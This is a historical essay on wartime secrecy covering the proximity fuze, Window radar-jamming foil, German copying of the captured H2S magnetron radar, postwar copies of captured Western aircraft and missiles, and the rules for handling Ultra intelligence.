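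German engineers already had the basic idea. Captured documents cited by the Naval Historical Center indicate that they began work on proximity fuzes in the early 1930s and continued until the war in Europe ended. They tried dozens of designs, but none entered service. The Americans, unlike the Germans, had a fuze that survived being fired from a gun and that factories could make by the million. British scientists had doubted that anyone could build such a fuze during the war. A single recovered dud would have shown the Germans that it was possible and how the Americans mounted and protected the vacuum tubes.

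The Germans would still have had to manufacture the fuze. American factories were making 40,000 a day by the end of 1944, but Howeth reports that only one company, Sylvania, produced the tubes in the quality and quantity needed. The Americans had taken about two years to get from the start of the project to full-scale production in September 1942. If a captured sample had let German engineers do it in half that time, a fuze lost on Sicily in the summer of 1943 could have led to German shells by the summer of 1944, while the bombing was at its height. One lost near Antwerp in October 1944 would have led to shells only in October 1945, five months after Germany surrendered. Halving the time is a guess, and Germany would probably have taken longer because its factories were under attack.

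Jamming the fuze might have taken less time. An enemy transmitter that produced a false beat could have set off shells prematurely, and early models were sensitive enough for sea waves to trigger them when they flew low. The wartime Navy reports describe all the US Army's fuzes as relatively vulnerable to countermeasures, although nobody had yet used any against them. According to NIST, postwar work on the fuze focused partly on protecting it against jamming. The generals were therefore right about this weakness. By late 1944, though, Germany had few aircraft left to protect, so it would have used jammers mainly to shield V-1s and troops.

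Germany obtained parts of the fuze after the ban ended. Invention & Technology says that the Germans collected shell fragments in the Ardennes but could not piece them together before the war ended. NavWeaps says that they recovered some whole fuzes that had failed to explode but could not reverse-engineer them. According to an American intelligence report mentioned by Allen, German commanders offered a reward for an intact fuze, so they knew what they were looking for. In either account, Germany got no usable copy in the remaining four and a half months of the war, but this doesn't show what its engineers could have done with two years.

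### What earlier use might have achieved

For the first year or so, the ban had almost no effect on the artillery, because no suitable fuze existed. The Navy's first model was too large for Army shells and too difficult to make in the numbers the Army needed. Developers gave little attention to ground use until late 1942, and they had a successful smaller model only by September 1943. Even then, the first version to enter production was for antiaircraft guns. Allen writes that by 1944 the Army had effective shells for most of its guns but could not use most of them. So the artillery lost less than a year of use. The loss began earlier for ships that could have fired the fuze at enemy-held coasts.

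First Army's report describes one battle in which the fuze might have helped a great deal. In August 1944, Allied forces trapped much of the German Seventh Army near Falaise in Normandy. For almost a week, American gunners and aircraft fired day and night on the roads out of the pocket while German troops tried to escape. The artillery did much the same thing with proximity fuzes in the Ardennes a few months later. Fewer German soldiers might have escaped from Falaise if the shells had burst above them.

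The proximity fuze would probably have helped less in the Hürtgen Forest. Artillery often could not help the infantry there because the two sides were fighting at close quarters among dense trees, and a better fuze would not have solved that problem. In some weeks, many guns were also out of action for other reasons. On 10 September, for example, 18 of First Army's field artillery battalions were using their trucks to haul supplies. But First Army was often short of artillery ammunition, which would have made a more lethal shell especially valuable.

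This evidence doesn't show how many lives the proximity fuze would have saved in land battles. Gunners could already get air bursts from time fuzes, so the benefit would have been the difference between the two. The Navy had figures for the fuze's use against aircraft, but these histories don't measure that difference against troops. The official history calls American records of what caused wounds and deaths "woefully inadequate", and German records for the period do not exist. It is also uncertain whether there would have been enough fuzes, since the Army would have needed enormous quantities.

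An earlier release would not simply have produced the Ardennes results sooner. It would have given German soldiers more time to learn to build cover over their trenches, and German engineers more time with the duds. American gunners would still have needed the same cautious, experimental period, perhaps in Normandy. They would also have faced a danger unrelated to secrecy, because shells sometimes burst early over friendly troops and the fuzes could go off near American observation planes.

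But secrecy made the gunners' inexperience worse. The Allies had been stockpiling fuzes for what the wartime Navy reports call a future "opportune" time, and when that time came, First Army had not finished showing its units how to use them. It could have trained more units on ranges in Britain or the United States during 1944 without leaving duds where the Germans could find them.

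## What happened when both sides held back radar-jamming foil?

Britain's radar-jamming foil, code-named Window, was much easier to copy than the proximity fuze because it took little more than a ruler and some metallised paper. Britain was close to using the foil in April 1942 but waited until July 1943, mainly because it feared that German bombers would use it too. Germany had already tested the same idea and was holding it back for much the same reason.

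### How foil jams a radar

A radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. When a wave reaches a strip of metal, it drives an electric current back and forth along the strip. If the strip is half a wavelength long, the current runs to the far end and back in the time the wave takes to complete one cycle. Each cycle then reinforces the current, like well-timed pushes on a swing, and the strip sends back a much stronger echo than its size would suggest. A bundle of strips drifting apart in the air can look like an aircraft on a radar screen.

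The foil's most important target was the Würzburg radar, which guided German night fighters from the ground and aimed guns and searchlights. Würzburg used a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres, and O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, explains that strips about 27 centimetres long would disrupt it. They would also disrupt Lichtenstein, the radar that the night fighters carried, because its wavelength of 61 centimetres was close enough. Davis (2006), in *Bombing the European Axis Powers*, says the strips had no effect on Freya, the German search radar. Foil could therefore hide the individual bombers in a raid, but the Germans would still know that a raid was coming.

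Foil had to fall where the German radars were, so Britain could not confine it to the sea as the Allies did the fuze. Anyone who picked up a strip could measure it and work out which wavelength it was meant to jam. To use the method against Britain, the Germans would only have to cut strips to suit British radars.

### Why Britain waited

The British Chiefs of Staff approved Window, the radar-jamming foil, in April 1942. They withdrew permission after Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that foil would affect the radar in night fighters as well as the radar that aimed guns, according to the official history of the bombing campaign, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961). Sir Sholto Douglas, who led Fighter Command, feared that German bombers would use foil to jam his night fighters' radar.

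This fear had some basis in the spring of 1942, when German bombers gutted much of central Exeter and badly damaged Bath, Norwich and York. But the raiding force was small. Germany had sent most of its bombers to Russia, and *The Dwindling Threat*, a chapter of the official history of Britain's home defence, describes the few units left in the west as short of aircraft and no longer modern. When more than 1,000 British aircraft bombed Cologne at the end of May, Germany responded by sending 80 or 90 crews to bomb Canterbury.

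The secret was also getting out. People throughout the Royal Air Force gossiped about Window, and it inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had been a complete failure. Then, in October 1942, a British scientific intelligence report said it was "certain" that the Germans fully understood the principle.

Sir Henry Tizard, another leading scientific adviser, thought this settled the matter in favour of using Window at once. Douglas still worried about what it would do to his fighters. At a meeting on 4 November, Bomber Command, which had the most to gain, barely argued its case. Its commander, Sir Arthur Harris, sent a deputy, who said concentrating 300 or more bombers an hour over a target was already disrupting the German defences. Tizard was absent, and the meeting led to another postponement.

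Harris later wrote that by 1942 he was certain the time had come to take such risks. Webster and Frankland find his apparent indifference hard to explain. They suggest he may have preferred to wait for the spring after missing the main bombing season of 1942.

By then the case for waiting was much weaker. In early 1943 the Air Ministry thought Germany could send at most 150 to 200 long-range bombers against Britain in a single effort, and in June it halved that estimate. O'Dell writes that Britain had also modified its radars to reduce the effect of foil, and that its newer sets worked on much shorter wavelengths. In April, Harris attended a conference that recommended using Window from 1 May. Attendees also learned that factories had been making too little foil, and in the wrong size.

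Even then the Chiefs of Staff postponed Window until after the invasion of Sicily, which began on 10 July. On 15 July, Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, was still worried about German retaliation. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, answered that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended". Churchill said the matter was too technical for the Cabinet and took responsibility for the decision.

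### The same secret in Germany

The German version of Window was called Düppel. When Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, saw test results for it in 1942, he was so alarmed that he banned further tests. According to O'Dell, the ban even covered research into defences against foil, in case the secret reached Britain. Britain and Germany were now each hiding the idea from an enemy that already had it. Japan's navy also developed its own version and used it in night battles around the Solomon Islands in mid-1943.

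Several countries thought of this, which isn't surprising. Radio engineers already knew that a piece of metal half a wavelength long makes a good aerial, and anyone trying to defeat a radar might think of throwing many of them into the air. Guarding documents and prototypes can't stop a rival from working out the same idea from what it already knows.

It is hard for the owner to find out whether this has happened. Germany had the same reason as Britain to keep quiet, so months without German foil were weak evidence that Germany hadn't thought of it. Germany would have looked much the same from London if it knew about foil and was hiding it.

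Britain waited another nine months despite the unusually strong evidence in the British intelligence report. By then, secrecy was no longer a good reason to wait. The remaining reason was the hope that Germany would not use foil if Britain did not. This restraint favoured Germany, because many more bombers were attacking Germany than Britain.

Göring had a better reason than the British to hold back foil, but his ban was a worse mistake than their delay. The British adapted their radars to foil while keeping it out of use, whereas the Germans knew about the danger and did little to prepare. The idea didn't stay secret for long, but the advantage lasted longer because knowing how a device works doesn't provide a defence against it.

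### Hamburg

On the night of 24 July 1943, Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, with orders to drop one bundle of foil a minute. O'Dell reports that they released 92 million strips, which produced echoes like those of 11,000 bombers. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly, and German controllers could not direct their fighters. "I cannot follow any hostiles; they are very cunning," one controller cried, according to *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of a history of the Royal Air Force.

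Only 12 bombers, or 1.5 per cent, failed to return that night, compared with 7.2 per cent in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier. The Air Ministry calculated that Window had saved 78 bombers. But the loss rates it used, 6.1 per cent for earlier heavy raids on Hamburg and 1.5 per cent for this one, imply a saving of about 36.

Bombers usually suffered heavier losses when they attacked the same city repeatedly, because the defenders concentrated their guns and fighters there. Foil let Bomber Command return to Hamburg three more times in nine days with relatively light losses. On 27 July, in dry weather, its incendiary bombs started a firestorm. Within 20 minutes, two out of three buildings in an area of 8.5 square miles were burning. Davis puts the number of dead at 45,000, most of them killed by carbon monoxide that seeped into the shelters. Foil contributed by helping a large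 force of bombers reach the city.

Webster and Frankland give these figures for the major British raids on Germany before and after the first use of foil:

| Raids in 1943 | Aircraft sent | Missing | Missing rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March to July | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% | 11.5% |
| First Hamburg raid, 24 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All four Hamburg raids | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
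| All major raids, 24 July to mid-November | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% | 6.6% |

The Ruhr had unusually heavy gun defences, which explains part of the fall in damage. But many later raids went deeper into Germany, which gave night fighters more time to attack. Webster and Frankland believe losses would have risen without Window.

Britain's Mosquito light bombers flew separately or in small groups, so the foil cloud around the main force did not protect them. Their loss rate rose over the same period, while the main force's fell. The Mosquitoes' tasks and targets may have changed, but the contrast makes it less likely that the German defences had simply weakened.

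### How quickly Germany adapted

The Germans realised what the British were doing on the second night, during a raid on Essen. Because of the foil, controllers on the ground could no longer guide each fighter towards a particular bomber. By 27 July they were broadcasting a running commentary on the position of the whole bomber force, and pilots looked for targets themselves. The foil even helped with this, because a huge cloud of false echoes showed roughly where the bombers were.

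Losses in the four Hamburg raids rose from 1.5 to 2.2, 3.5 and then 4.0 per cent. Violent thunderstorms during the last raid, rather than the Germans, caused part of this increase.

German fighters also began gathering over the target and looking for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights, a tactic called Wild Boar. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of an official history of Canada's air force, quotes a radar operator who said his radar had "nothing to do" with his crew's success over Berlin. Bomber Command lost 47 of 622 aircraft (7.6 per cent) in a raid on Berlin on 31 August. Bombers that strayed outside the foil cloud suffered most. Berlin was a harder target than Hamburg, but Bomber Command could not sustain an offensive with losses that high.

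The Germans then introduced a new airborne radar, SN-2, which used frequencies the foil did not affect. O'Dell writes that most night fighters had it by early 1944. Average British losses over Germany rose to 6.3 per cent in January, and in a raid on Nuremberg at the end of March, German defences destroyed 95 of 795 bombers.

But foil remained useful against guns. On the night of 24 March 1944, strong winds scattered both the strips and the bombers, and the British attributed 50 of their 72 losses to radar-guided guns. German fighters had regained most of their effectiveness within about six months, while German gunners still had trouble with foil after eight.

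### When Germany copied Window

Germany began dropping foil on Britain in the autumn of 1943. Its strips were 80 centimetres long, about three times as long as the British ones, to match longer radar wavelengths. TIME magazine reported that civilians in south-east England puzzled over the shiny strips. German bombers had twice broken through London's defences in a week but did very little military damage.

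*The Dwindling Threat* concludes that foil could not be decisive because German bombing had become so poor. Even when the defences did not interfere effectively, many crews could not find their targets. On the night after the first Hamburg raid, about 50 German crews set out for Hull with 70 tons of bombs, and none of the bombs hit the city.

Webster and Frankland likewise judge that Germany made little effective use of foil against Britain or in the Mediterranean. German aircraft did drop it during their destructive raid on the Italian port of Bari in December 1943, so the fear of copying had some basis. By 1943, though, Germany would have needed more aircraft and better-trained crews, as well as a way to confuse British radar, to repeat the bombing of 1940 and 1941.

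### What the delay cost

In July 1943 Portal estimated that Window could have saved 230 British bombers since the beginning of April, compared with 16 German ones. The Chiefs of Staff put the British figure at 286, equal to a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. Webster and Frankland report both estimates.

The Chiefs' figure is exactly a third of the 858 British bombers lost between 1 April and 14 July, and Portal's is about a third of a different total, 682. The fraction matches a forecast by Bomber Command's researchers and is close to an Air Staff estimate from March. The Air Staff attributed 70 per cent of combat losses to night fighters and thought radar guided about half of those fighters. Preventing all the losses caused by radar-guided fighters would therefore have saved 35 per cent of the bombers being shot down.

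This assumes that a night fighter without radar guidance would shoot down nothing, which Webster and Frankland rightly criticise. The Air Staff's own figures for radar-aimed guns would have added another 20 percentage points, though, so it may have allowed for some failure. The larger problem is that applying the same saving to every week from April to July ignores the possibility that the Germans would adapt. The Chiefs also assumed that all 286 bombers would still have been flying in July, although the Germans would have shot some down on later raids.

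The results after July allow a rough check. The missing rate fell from 4.7 per cent in the Battle of the Ruhr to 4.1 per cent in the following four months. The same reduction during the Ruhr raids would have saved about 115 bombers, half Portal's figure. This estimate may be too low if losses were about to rise anyway, or too high if the later targets were easier. At seven men per heavy bomber, 115 aircraft would have carried about 800 men, and 286 about 2,000.

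None of these figures covers 1942. From Balloons to Drones, a website on air power, reports that Bomber Command lost 305 aircraft to fighters between July and December of that year. If radar guided half of those fighters, as the Air Staff assumed for 1943, foil might have prevented up to about 150 of the losses. The true number was probably smaller, because some of the aircraft were lost in daylight and the Germans would have adapted.

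Portal's comparison of 230 British bombers with 16 German ones also leaves out people on the ground. Morrison mainly worried about what German crews might do to British towns if they got through, and the number of German aircraft saved does not measure that. Still, Germany had so few bombers available that the danger in 1943 was much smaller than two years earlier.

Bomber Command's growth was a better argument for waiting than secrecy. Foil could surprise the German defences only once, and the force grew from 88 four-engined bombers in January 1942 to 978 in July 1943, so using foil in 1942 would have used up the surprise on a much weaker force. Axelrod's threshold rule could justify saving it for the larger one. But apart from Harris's possible wish to wait for the spring, the British debate was mostly about retaliation. Waiting also preserved the surprise partly because Göring had stopped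 his own side from preparing for foil, which nobody in London could have counted on.

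## What did rivals learn from captured equipment?

Britain had worried that using its radar-jamming foil would give Germany the idea, but Germany already had it. The British bombing radar H2S was a better test of the fear behind operational restrictions. Germany recovered a set in February 1943, days after bombers first used it, and German engineers had copied its most secret part by May at the latest. But when the war ended two years later, very few German aircraft carried a radar based on the copy. The Soviet Union later gained much more from an American bomber and an American missile.

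### Why H2S needed the magnetron

H2S let bomber crews find towns at night or through cloud. A rotating dish under the aircraft swept a radio beam over the ground, and a screen showed the echoes as a rough map. Buildings gave strong echoes, while water gave almost none. Earlier aids such as Gee depended on transmitters in Britain and reached only about 350 kilometres, but H2S worked wherever the bomber went.

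The radar needed a narrow beam to distinguish a town from the fields around it. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With waves 9 centimetres long, a dish 70 centimetres across gives a beam of about 7 degrees. Older airborne radars used waves 1.5 metres long and would have needed a dish nearly 12 metres across to produce a beam that narrow.

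The cavity magnetron produced powerful 9-centimetre waves. It is a copper block with a hole through the middle and a ring of smaller cavities opening into it. A heated cathode in the centre gives off electrons, and a magnet bends their paths so that they sweep past the openings. This makes the electric field in each cavity oscillate, much as blowing across the mouth of a bottle makes the air inside vibrate. The size of the cavities sets the wavelength. According to *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013), the first one that John Randall and Harry Boot ran at Birmingham University, in February 1940, produced 400 watts. That was about a hundred times the power previously available at that wavelength.

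### The argument over flying it

Any bomber might crash in Germany, so the British government at first told the designers of H2S to use the klystron instead of the magnetron. The klystron was easy to destroy because it was made mostly of glass and fragile metal parts, and British officials believed that Germany already knew how it worked. But the klystron sets had only a twentieth to a thirtieth of the power of the magnetron sets, and they could detect a town from 10 miles away, compared with 35 miles for the magnetron.

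A magnetron was likely to survive a crash because it was a solid lump of copper. In the most successful test of destroying one with explosives, the charge blew a ten-foot hole in the side of an aircraft, but an expert still worked out the magnetron's dimensions from the fragments.

On 15 July 1942 the Secretary of State for Air ended work on the klystron version but put off deciding whether bombers could carry the magnetron over enemy territory.

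American scientists strongly opposed it. Bernard Lovell, the physicist who led the H2S team, described their visit that year in an interview for Web of Stories. They told him that they had tried to reproduce H2S and could not make it work. They also thought the magnetron could win the war, and that Germany would use it against the Allies if Britain lost the secret. Lovell's team answered that Germany would need two years to develop a radar from a captured magnetron and might already be working on one. The Americans changed their minds once H2S was in service. Lovell said that the US air force urgently demanded sets for its own bombers, and that American scientists soon built a 3-centimetre version called H2X.

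By the end of 1942, 24 bombers had H2S radar. Lovell recalled that the Secretary of State would not let them use it over enemy territory until the Russians held the line of the Volga. This condition makes sense if the main worry was a long war, because a Soviet collapse would have given Germany years to use a captured magnetron. When H2S first guided bombers to Hamburg at the end of January 1943, the German army at Stalingrad, on the Volga, was about to surrender.

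In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, Lovell estimated that secrecy delayed the equipment by six months, and that this led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping. Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, used a radar built from the same parts as H2S. German submarines could already detect its older 1.5-metre radar and dive in time.

Lovell said his figure was "just calculation", and it is probably too high. The ban on flying over Germany can't have delayed the sets' use by six months, since no squadron had them until late in 1942. The designers spent about half a year on the klystron, but they were testing magnetron sets at the same time. Coastal Command also faced less risk of capture, because a magnetron lost over the Atlantic would almost certainly sink. Officials recognised this in September 1942 and gave priority to the submarine-hunting version.

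### How Germany copied H2S

On the night of 2 February 1943, a German night fighter shot down a Stirling bomber carrying an H2S radar set near Rotterdam. The electronics firm Telefunken collected the pieces, and the Germans named the set after the city. On 22 February a committee of scientists, officers and manufacturers met in Berlin to decide what to do with it. The committee's minutes run to 525 pages, making this one of the best-documented captures of the war. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows them meeting by meeting.

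The committee ordered six exact copies of the H2S radar. Bauer thinks this was sensible, since designing a new radar would have taken at least a year and H2S was already known to work.

| Date | Time since capture | What German engineers had done |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 1943 | 6 weeks | Apparently made and tested a copy of the magnetron |
| 19 May 1943 | 3½ months | Delivered four magnetron copies |
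| June 1943 | 4 to 5 months | Flown a set rebuilt mainly from British parts, and almost finished one with German valves |
| February 1944 | 1 year | Flown Berlin A, their own redesign, at half the size of H2S |
| Mid-1944 | 17 months | Delivered about 35 Berlin A sets |
| Early 1945 | About 2 years | Put a version for night fighters into combat |

The early copies worked badly. In July 1943 one had a range of 6 kilometres, when the engineers expected at least 20. By October the best set could reach 60 or 70. The screen was especially difficult because every one the Germans had found was broken, so they had to design their own. Captured airmen also confirmed that H2S was mainly for navigation. One official suggested taking a prisoner on a test flight to ask how the German set compared with the original.

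Manufacturing the magnetron was a much bigger obstacle than understanding it. The company making most of the magnetrons normally produced X-ray equipment, and around September 1943 bombing destroyed its magnetron branch. Telefunken took over but could supply only five a month, when the committee wanted 100. Good magnets, valves and test instruments were also scarce. Bauer's *LMS10 versus CV64* reports that British scientists tested eight German copies from late in the war and found considerable machining faults, though three performed like the original.

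Bauer believes Germany built about 500 Berlin systems, of which perhaps 100 were operational when the war ended. By then the German air force had little use for a radar that helped bombers find cities.

The capture could still have done Britain serious harm if German factories had worked faster. German trials showed that short-wave radar was the best defense against Window, since jamming it might take 25 times as much foil. If German night fighters and guns had received such radars in early 1944, Window would have lost much of its remaining value.

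Germany also kept up with newer models as more bombers crashed. By March 1944 Telefunken had nearly rebuilt an American 3-centimetre radar. According to the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Meddo Bericht*, engineers X-rayed its magnetron and other valves to see inside without breaking them, then flew the set in a captured American bomber. A rule that delays the first loss therefore protects more than one model, since it also delays when the rival can start learning from each improvement.

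### Detectors and jammers

Germany could use what it had learned without copying H2S. H2S gave off strong pulses that a receiver on the right wavelength could pick up from far away. Doubling the distance cuts the strength of an echo to a sixteenth, because the pulse has to travel out and back, but cuts the signal at a detector, which receives the pulse directly, only to a quarter.

The German detector, Naxos, had a small antenna that spun about 1,400 times a minute, so it crossed the H2S beam several times as the beam swept past. A crystal diode picked up the pulses, and a screen showed the direction they came from. The German navy had five sets by May 1943. In October a Naxos on Telefunken's test tower found the direction of bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away.

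Even so, production was slow because reliable diodes were hard to make. In April 1944 Germany had only 30 of the version meant for night fighters, and none had yet reached the forces. Jammer production went worse. The committee hoped for 300 a week but could not get enough valves, and those it tested were too weak.

When Britain learned of Naxos in the spring of 1944, some people wanted to stop using H2S. Dudley Saward, Bomber Command's radar liaison officer, found that losses had fallen from 4 to 2 per cent of flights since Naxos appeared. Naxos was therefore not a disaster, but it may still have caused some losses, because Britain had introduced a new display to warn crews of approaching fighters over the same period. In July 1944 the RAF's chief signals officer recommended keeping H2S switched off until the bombers were within 40 miles of enemy territory. Germany could have built a receiver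 without the Rotterdam set if it had noticed the pulses and identified their wavelength, but its engineers learned the exact wavelength from the wreckage.

That same month, a German night fighter landed by mistake at an airfield in Suffolk, which helped settle the argument. Its crew said that their Naxos detector gave only early warning, but that another detector let them home in on Monica, the radar that British bombers used to watch for fighters behind them. Bomber Command told its crews to switch Monica off.

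Germany also captured receivers for Gee, the older British navigation aid. A Gee receiver compared the arrival times of pulses from several ground stations to work out the aircraft's position. *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of Canada's official air force history, describes German surprise at how well a set from a downed bomber performed. Germany began jamming Gee in August 1942, five months after the first major raid that used it. Some German crews who bombed Britain in 1944 navigated with copied receivers, using the signals from Britain's own transmitters.

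Britain wanted to use the Würzburg radar that commandos seized at Bruneval in France in February 1942 to understand the German defences, and had no need to copy it. But the captured parts were not enough. The Canadian history reports that British intelligence fully understood the radar's role in guiding fighters only after finding more of these radars around night-fighter bases.

### What was secret about the magnetron?

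By 1943 the idea of a cavity magnetron was several years old. Blanchard and colleagues trace it through patents in the United States and Germany, including two from Telefunken itself. In 1936 and 1937, two Soviet engineers in Leningrad built a four-cavity magnetron that produced 300 watts at a wavelength of 9 centimetres, but they could not increase its power without burning out the cathode. Japanese researchers had an even more powerful one in 1939.

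The Soviet work was not secret. After the war, a German engineer told Allied interrogators that it had reached Germany by about 1940, according to the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *CIOS XXXII 87*. But nobody there took much interest until they learned the Allies were using such short waves. Otto Hachenberg, whom Telefunken had sent to collect the Rotterdam wreckage, wrote in a 1943 report that the magnetron was a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell told Web of Stories that he was astonished to read this some 60 years later.

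Lovell gave two reasons why Germany had not built its own. Turning a magnetron that works on a laboratory bench into a sealed tube that can fly in an aircraft is difficult, and British industry had done it brilliantly. Hachenberg also told him that Hitler had ordered engineers to carry on with their existing equipment. Britain nearly made the same mistake in 1940, when Lovell's superiors were told to move everyone onto existing radars.

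Unlike the Soviet paper, the Rotterdam set showed Germany that the device worked in combat and was worth a large effort. The American scientists were right that losing a set would change what Germany did, although they were wrong to treat the principle as a British secret.

### Two successful copies

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world, and the United States had refused to supply it to the Soviet Union. The Soviets kept all three. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft as exactly as possible. Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, flew another and kept the third for reference.

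The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, nearly three years after the first landing and 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had taken about two years from the prototype contract to the original's first flight, so copying was no quicker by that measure. But it gave the Soviet Union a proven design with electronics and other equipment that its industry had not yet mastered.

Copying the aircraft was still hard. Boeing had used aluminium sheet measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres. Using the next thickness up throughout would have made the aircraft too heavy, and the next one down too weak, so the engineers chose the thickness part by part. Their aircraft was only about 1 per cent heavier than the original. For the engines, they could draw on earlier American designs that Soviet factories had built under licence. The Soviet Union built about 850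 Tu-4s, and some survive, so the copying is not in dispute.

The Sidewinder was a small American missile that steered towards the heat of an aircraft's engine. Taiwanese pilots fired it at Chinese fighters on 24 September 1958, in the first combat use of guided air-to-air missiles. In the most popular account, one stuck in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. In other accounts, the Chinese found missiles on the ground. China eventually passed one to the Soviet Union, which had its own version, the K-13, in service by about 1960.

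The United States had worked on the Sidewinder for about ten years, so this copy saved far more time than the Tu-4 did. The missile was cleverly designed but simple to build. Small wheels on the tail fins, spun by the passing air, kept it from rolling, and anyone who took it apart could see how they worked. Gennady Sokolovsky, a Soviet missile engineer, later compared studying it to a university course in missile construction. There is very good evidence that the Soviets copied the missile, but the evidence for the story of the MiG is weaker.

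### Two uncertain cases

A Serbian missile crew shot down an American F-117 stealth aircraft on 27 March 1999. Its flat panels reflected radar waves away from their source, and its coatings absorbed some of the rest. Much of the wreck went to a museum in Belgrade. In 2011 Croatia's former military chief of staff said that Chinese agents had bought other pieces from local farmers. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, had just made its first known flight.

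The timing is only weak evidence that the captured F-117 wreckage led to China's J-20. The J-20 first flew almost 12 years later and looks nothing like the F-117, which was designed in the 1970s. China also had other ways to learn about stealth. The theory behind the F-117's flat panels came partly from a Soviet physicist's published work, and in 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal military aircraft data, including files on newer American stealth fighters. Samples of the F-117's coatings might have been useful, but there is no public proof of what anyone learned from them.

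The Serbian crew had also found a way to shoot down the aircraft before they had any of its parts. Their commander, Zoltán Dani, credited his use of a long-wavelength radar, against which stealth shaping is less effective, and his practice of switching on the missile-guidance radar only briefly. American aircraft had also been flying predictable routes.

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone. Iran said it had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran showed a full-sized copy in May 2014 and said that November that a copy had flown. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and Israeli officials said it was modelled on the RQ-170.

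Iran clearly copied the shape of the captured aircraft, and by 2018 it could fly a similar one a long way. It is much less clear whether Iran reproduced the sensors, the secure communications or the materials that made the original hard to detect. Iranian officials had good reason to exaggerate what they had learned, and American officials had reason to play down the loss.

### What decided the outcome

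| Equipment | Obtained | First known working copy | Time taken | Evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2S | February 1943 | Summer 1943 | 4 to 6 months | Very good: committee minutes |
| B-29 | July 1944 | May 1947 | 34 months | Very good: surviving aircraft |
| Sidewinder | September 1958 | In service about 1960 | About 2 years | Very good: close likeness and engineers' accounts |
| F-117 | March 1999 | None known | None known | Weak: reports that agents bought parts |
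| RQ-170 | December 2011 | November 2014, according to Iran | About 3 years | Good for the shape, weak for the contents |

The German copy was the fastest in the table but the least useful to its makers. German engineers were at least as skilled as the Soviet team that copied the Sidewinder, but Germany was short of materials, its factories were overstretched, and it was defeated two years later. The Soviet Union could put hundreds of factories to work on the Tu-4 in peacetime. To predict the harm from a capture, an owner should therefore consider what the rival can manufacture and how long the advantage will matter, as well as how skilled its engineers are.

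Captured objects also differ in how much of the secret they reveal. A Sidewinder shows an engineer most of what he needs to know. A magnetron shows its shape, but not how to seal it, prepare its cathode or make thousands to the same standard. The proximity fuze was an extreme case, since Germany had understood the idea for years and still could not produce one. Even then a sample helps, because engineers can test their own attempts against one that works.

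How much rivals learned also depended on the condition of the equipment. Tupolev had three whole bombers and could take one apart, while the German committee spent months on a screen because it had seen only fragments of it.

Countering a technology is often easier than copying it, but the H2S case shows that it can still be slow. Naxos was far simpler than H2S, yet Germany struggled to make enough for its night fighters. Jamming Gee was easier because the Germans could use larger transmitters on the ground. Some countermeasures, like the Serbian one, need no captured equipment, so banning use where a rival might recover the wreckage would not prevent them.

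### The captures nobody remembers

These cases can't be used to estimate how often capture leads to a copy, because they are famous partly for what rivals did with the equipment. Suppose rivals capture 20 devices and copy five. If historians record all five copies but only three of the 15 failures, the copying rate will appear to be about 63%, when it is really 25%.

Some attempts to copy captured equipment failed. The Soviet Union obtained an American Sparrow missile during the Vietnam War and developed a copy, the K-25, but dropped it in favour of its own design.

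Other biases make capture seem less dangerous than it is. A government that learns something valuable from a rival's equipment will often keep quiet about it, particularly if it has found a weakness it can exploit later. Owners also tend to keep their best equipment where nobody can capture it, so the equipment rivals do capture may be older or less important. For example, the F-117 had been in service for 16 years when Serbia shot one down.

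An owner may not know that its equipment has been captured. In 1969 an American D-21 spy drone failed to turn back after crossing China and came down in the Soviet Union. Tupolev's design bureau studied the wreckage and planned its own version, the Voron, which it never built. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that had made the D-21, learned of the capture in the 1980s, when a CIA officer brought him a piece of the drone.

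## How have militaries used secrets without exposing them?

Militaries usually limit how they use secret equipment and intelligence, rather than using them freely or not at all. The United States could have avoided losing its D-21 drone by never flying it, but then the drone would have been useless. To reduce the risk of exposure, militaries have disguised where their information came from, guarded equipment or prepared to destroy it, sent allies weaker versions, and flown aircraft only where a wreck would fall on friendly territory.

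The best-documented of these compromises concerns Ultra, the intelligence that British and American codebreakers obtained by reading the enemy's most important ciphers, many of them produced on the German Enigma machine. If the Germans had noticed the Allies acting on facts that could only have come from decrypted messages, they could have changed their ciphers, and the Allies might have lost this intelligence on every front at once.

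### The rules for using Ultra

In March 1944 the US War Department sent its commanders in Europe rules it had agreed with Britain for handling Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted enemy messages. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a history prepared for the board that oversaw American codebreaking, reprints them. At an army headquarters, the main recipients were the commander, the chief of staff and the heads of intelligence and operations. Normally, nobody below that level could see Ultra. Each recipient signed a form acknowledging the penalties for disclosing it, even after the war. Special Liaison Units, small teams at each headquarters, held the ciphers and delivered the messages, and at lower headquarters they also collected and destroyed the copies.

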